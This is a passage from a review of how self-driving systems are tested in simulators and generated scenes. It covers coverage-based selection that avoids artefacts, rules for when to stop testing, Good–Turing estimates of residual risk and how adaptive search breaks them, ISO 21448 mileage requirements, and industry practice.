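On the simulator events, WM-Cov kept almost as many valid failures as the risk-only rule and reached two and a half times its coverage. Choosing for coverage alone added only one percentage point of coverage, and more than half of the runs it chose were artefacts. The coverage formula also counts artefacts, so they may account for some of the coverage in the random and coverage-only rows.

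WM-Cov's zeros in the artefact columns are less impressive than they look. Artefact risk is high by definition for runs labelled as artefacts or invalid, so a rule that subtracts it will tend to avoid them. The simulator events may also have been easy to sort. The counts of 230 collisions and 989 cases of hard braking match the other totals exactly if every collision was valid and every artefact was a case of hard braking. In that case, choosing only collisions would have avoided every artefact.

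The mixed collection is harder because risky runs include many artefacts. When the researchers raised the share of artefact-like runs from 10 to 55 percent, the risk-only rule chose 67 artefacts instead of 26, while WM-Cov still chose none. In the original mix, however, WM-Cov found only five more valid failures and one more kind of failure than random choice. Its main advantage there was avoiding seven artefacts that someone would otherwise have had to sort out by hand.

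Labelling is the weak point of the method. In a check of 141 runs, the labels matched exactly in only 41 percent, although they agreed completely on which runs were artefacts. Most disagreements were about duplicates. A developer can often recognise a broken scene, but it is harder to decide whether two crashes have the same cause, and every count of failure kinds depends on that decision.

### What 440 requests to DriveArena establish

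Cui and colleagues tried their bookkeeping on a real generator, DriveArena, by sending it 360 requests. They made 15 requests for each combination of two driving systems (UniAD and VAD), two run lengths and six prompts, such as fog at dawn with cyclists. These requests produced 304 complete runs and 56 partial ones. A second set of 80 requests, which used different routes and two of the prompts, produced 74 complete runs and six partial ones.

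| Driving system and run length | Complete runs, first set | Complete runs, second set |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, 5 seconds | 84 of 90 | 18 of 20 |
| UniAD, 7.5 seconds | 58 of 90 | 18 of 20 |
| VAD, 5 seconds | 90 of 90 | 20 of 20 |
| VAD, 7.5 seconds | 72 of 90 | 18 of 20 |

In the first set, 97 percent of the five-second runs were complete, but only 72 percent of the longer ones were. Fifteen of the 56 partial runs came from one combination, UniAD under cloudy skies for 7.5 seconds, in which the driving software never responded. In the second set, at least eight of the ten requests for that combination worked, so the missing responses in the first set were probably due to a technical fault rather than the weather.

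These figures don't measure how safely either system drives. Cui and colleagues do not report crashes for these runs, and they did not independently check whether the images matched the reference images meant to guide them. A run counts as complete if it left a full record, which is a much weaker condition than valid coverage. The runs are also very short. A car at 50 km/h travels only about 100 metres in 7.5 seconds.

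The trial does show why a tester should record what happened to every request. If crowded or unusual scenes fail to finish more often than easy ones, dropping unfinished runs removes difficult situations from the results and makes the car look safer.

### Three conditions for stopping

Cui and colleagues propose that a tester can stop when three conditions hold:

1. Valid coverage has hardly grown over a recent window of runs.
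2. Few or no new kinds of valid failure have appeared in that window.
3. The confidence interval for the failure probability is narrow.

The share of artefacts must also be low, and every required condition must have valid runs. The tester sets all the limits. In a trial on the mixed collection, WM-Cov reached its stopping point after 66 runs and the coverage-only rule after 109. The rule described for that trial omits the third requirement. If about three quarters of the 66 runs were failures, as in the selection of 100, the interval would be about 20 percentage points wide.

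A search can meet all three stopping conditions while testing only a narrow range of scenes. Suppose a tester generates 200 left turns at one junction in dry daylight. The runs soon cover every traffic pattern at that junction, and the car keeps failing in the same two ways. Coverage stops growing, no new kinds of failure appear, and the estimated failure probability settles. But the tester has learned nothing about rain, darkness or other junctions. The requirement that no driving condition be missing helps only if the tester thought to list those conditions.

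The third condition is also easiest to meet where the car does well. By the 3/N bound, about 60 runs without a failure give an interval five percentage points wide. If 15 percent of runs fail, an interval of the same width takes about 780 runs. A search that stays in easy situations will therefore look finished much sooner than one that keeps finding failures.

A short window can also lead a tester to stop too early. If each run has a 1 percent chance of revealing a new kind of failure, a window of 50 runs will reveal none in 61 percent of cases. A tester who checks the rule after every run has many chances to stop at one of these windows.

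Software testers use similar rules. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a search covers fewer than ten new branches of a program in 15 minutes. Such a rule measures how productive the search has been recently, but to decide whether to continue, the tester needs to know how likely the next run is to show something new.

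### Counting what has appeared only once

Ecologists have a similar problem when they sample insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies their methods to software testing. Each test is like an insect, and each kind of behaviour is like a species. The chance that the next test shows a new kind is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of tests.

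The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next test will show a new kind of behaviour by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 200 tests have produced six kinds that occurred only once, the estimate is 6/200, or 3 percent. The tester can then expect to run about 33 more tests to see another new kind.

For 194 of the 200 tests, at least one of the other 199 is of the same kind. The remaining six are the only tests of their kinds, so each would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. One more test produced the same way should therefore have about a 6 in 200 chance of being a new kind.

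The kinds have to include safe behaviour, because if only failures counted and none had occurred, the estimate would be zero even after five tests. Böhme instead counts features such as the paths a program takes. A failure of a kind not yet seen would also be new, so the chance of seeing anything new is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new kind of failure. For a car, the kinds might include stopping early, stopping late and swerving, as well as each type of collision.

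Unlike the 3/N bound, this estimate still works after failures have occurred, but it has no built-in margin for chance. If the expected count is six, the observed count could easily be three or nine, which would give estimates of 1.5 or 4.5 percent. The estimate can also fall to zero when every kind seen so far has occurred at least twice, even though risk remains.

The result depends on what counts as a kind. DoppelTest found 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. If a tester treated every accident as its own kind, all 52 kinds would have occurred once, and the estimate would be about 16 percent. With four kinds among 52 accidents, at most three can have occurred only once, so the estimate from accidents would be below 1 percent. A tester could therefore conclude from the same results either that testing has barely begun or that it is nearly complete. The poor agreement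 on duplicates in the WM-Cov check is a serious problem for using this estimate on generated scenes.

Seeing a situation once also gives little protection. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a machine-learning system has met fewer than a chosen number of times. After a single run with a pedestrian crossing at night, such crossings are no longer unseen, but that run does not show that the car can handle them.

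### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of seeing each kind of behaviour stays the same from one test to the next. Böhme allows those chances to be uneven, so a tester can choose more night scenes. But the chances must not change much during testing, and search-based testing changes them on purpose.

Suppose the first 50 of the 200 tests were random and produced six kinds of failure that each appeared once. The estimated chance that the next test would show something new was then 6/50, or 12 percent. A genetic algorithm then ran 150 variations of one known crash, and all of them ended in the same kind of crash. The count of six stayed the same, so the estimate fell to 6/200, or 3 percent. That is too low for another random test, which still has about a 12 percent chance of showing something new, and too high for another variation of the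 same crash, which has almost none.

A search can also suddenly become more productive. Böhme tested an image-processing library with AFL, a program that keeps and varies inputs that reach new code. After ten minutes, AFL had covered 70.5 percent of the code, and the statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent. Coverage actually reached 83.3 percent, because the search had found a way into a new part of the program. After an hour, the forecasts were nearly exact.

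Böhme expects this problem to fade in long tests as discoveries become rare, but driving simulators are too slow for that to help much. AFL-style tools can run a small program thousands of times a second, while CARLA, at 30 seconds a run, completes 2,880 runs a day. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, later found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for adaptive tools. An engineer who relied on them might stop a test that would have to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

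They proposed two corrections. A reset estimate restarts its count of kinds seen exactly once whenever the search adds a new parent input. A local estimate treats each parent separately, because the chances of seeing each kind stay fixed while the program varies the same parent. It then averages the results, weighting each parent by how often the program picks it.

Another problem is that one test can reveal many new features at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example where the hundredth test enters a long, unexplored part of a program and raises the number of features seen once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 tests gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such feature. There are three, so the estimate is 3 percent. In non-adaptive testing, this change reduced the median error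 to about a fifth.

They then combined it with the local estimate and tested all three versions on eight programs with adaptive search. The table gives the typical error as a factor, calculated from their average errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate | Typical error with adaptive search |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Local | about 70 times too high |
| Local, counting tests instead of features | about 33 times too high |

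The reset estimate is dangerous because it could lead a tester to stop far too early. The other two are safer but may keep a tester working long after new discoveries have become rare, partly because new parents have hardly any tests. If two kinds have each appeared only once in one parent's 100 tests, and a new parent's only test has produced one such kind, the local estimates are 2 and 100 percent. They average 51 percent if the program picks both parents equally often. This problem would probably be worse for genetic algorithms for driving tests, since they replace much of their population every round and each parent has only a few offspring.

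Importance sampling weights do not help here, because a genetic algorithm does not normally provide the probability of each test it produces.

A more practical solution is to reserve part of the budget for random tests after the search. If six of 200 random tests show kinds of behaviour that the search missed, then about 3 percent of all such tests would be expected to do so. At 30 seconds a run, this check takes 100 minutes, and it works however the search chose its tests. The estimate covers only situations that the random tests can produce, so it excludes roundabouts if the tests come from a world model that never generates them.

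### What a standard asks and what companies do

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but its sensors or software cannot handle a situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains the standard's stopping rule for road tests. If A is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour per kilometre, and α is the accepted chance of wrongly passing the system, the car must drive

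−ln(α) / A

kilometres without any hazardous behaviour. With α at 5 percent, this is the 3/N bound again, so a limit of one hazardous event per million kilometres requires three million kilometres.

If an event occurs, the test has failed. Depending on how severe the event could be, the developers must change the system and start a new test. They must not extend the old test to 4.74 million kilometres and accept one event. That would be a valid 5 percent test if planned from the start, but as an extension it would give a car exactly at the limit a second chance, raising its overall chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent.

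The rule also requires the test to sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones, for example through a suitable choice of routes. Driving three million kilometres on the same dry motorway would satisfy the formula but not this requirement. The formula gives a distance but no measure of coverage, so developers have to justify their coverage by argument.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. The experts reported no generally accepted way to show that test evidence is comprehensive enough. Their companies choose tests according to the function, its requirements and the stage of development. They typically start with simulation, add real hardware, and then move to test tracks and public roads, though they may return to simulation when the software changes. They judge the results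 by measures such as collisions, scenario coverage, human interventions and comfort. Nine interviews cannot represent the industry, and the researchers found seven of the participants through their own contacts.

The carmaker in the earlier review by Song and colleagues already uses recorded driving data to work towards scenario coverage. Its practitioners found the one paper on completeness highly relevant, but the review does not settle what the coverage target should be, what level is achievable, how to measure coverage, or how it relates to safety. The practitioners also rated the credibility of simulators, including generative ones, at 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency. Much of their scenario collection is recordings they cannot yet freely modify, which limits their use of search.

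Coverage can be measured against a fixed list of dangerous situations. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, uses 95 types of conflict from a large US study of human drivers. People label some ten-second driving scenes by hand, and a model that understands images and text learns from these examples to label more scenes. A smaller model then learns to predict the labels from data that the car's perception software has already computed, so it needs little enough extra computation to run on large collections.

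With such labels, a company can see which types of conflict are rare or missing in its data and use a world model to generate them. But the 95 types come from human driving, and self-driving cars can cause trouble in other ways. Autoware.Universe, for example, stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts. A company could find examples of all 95 types and still have no category for that fault.
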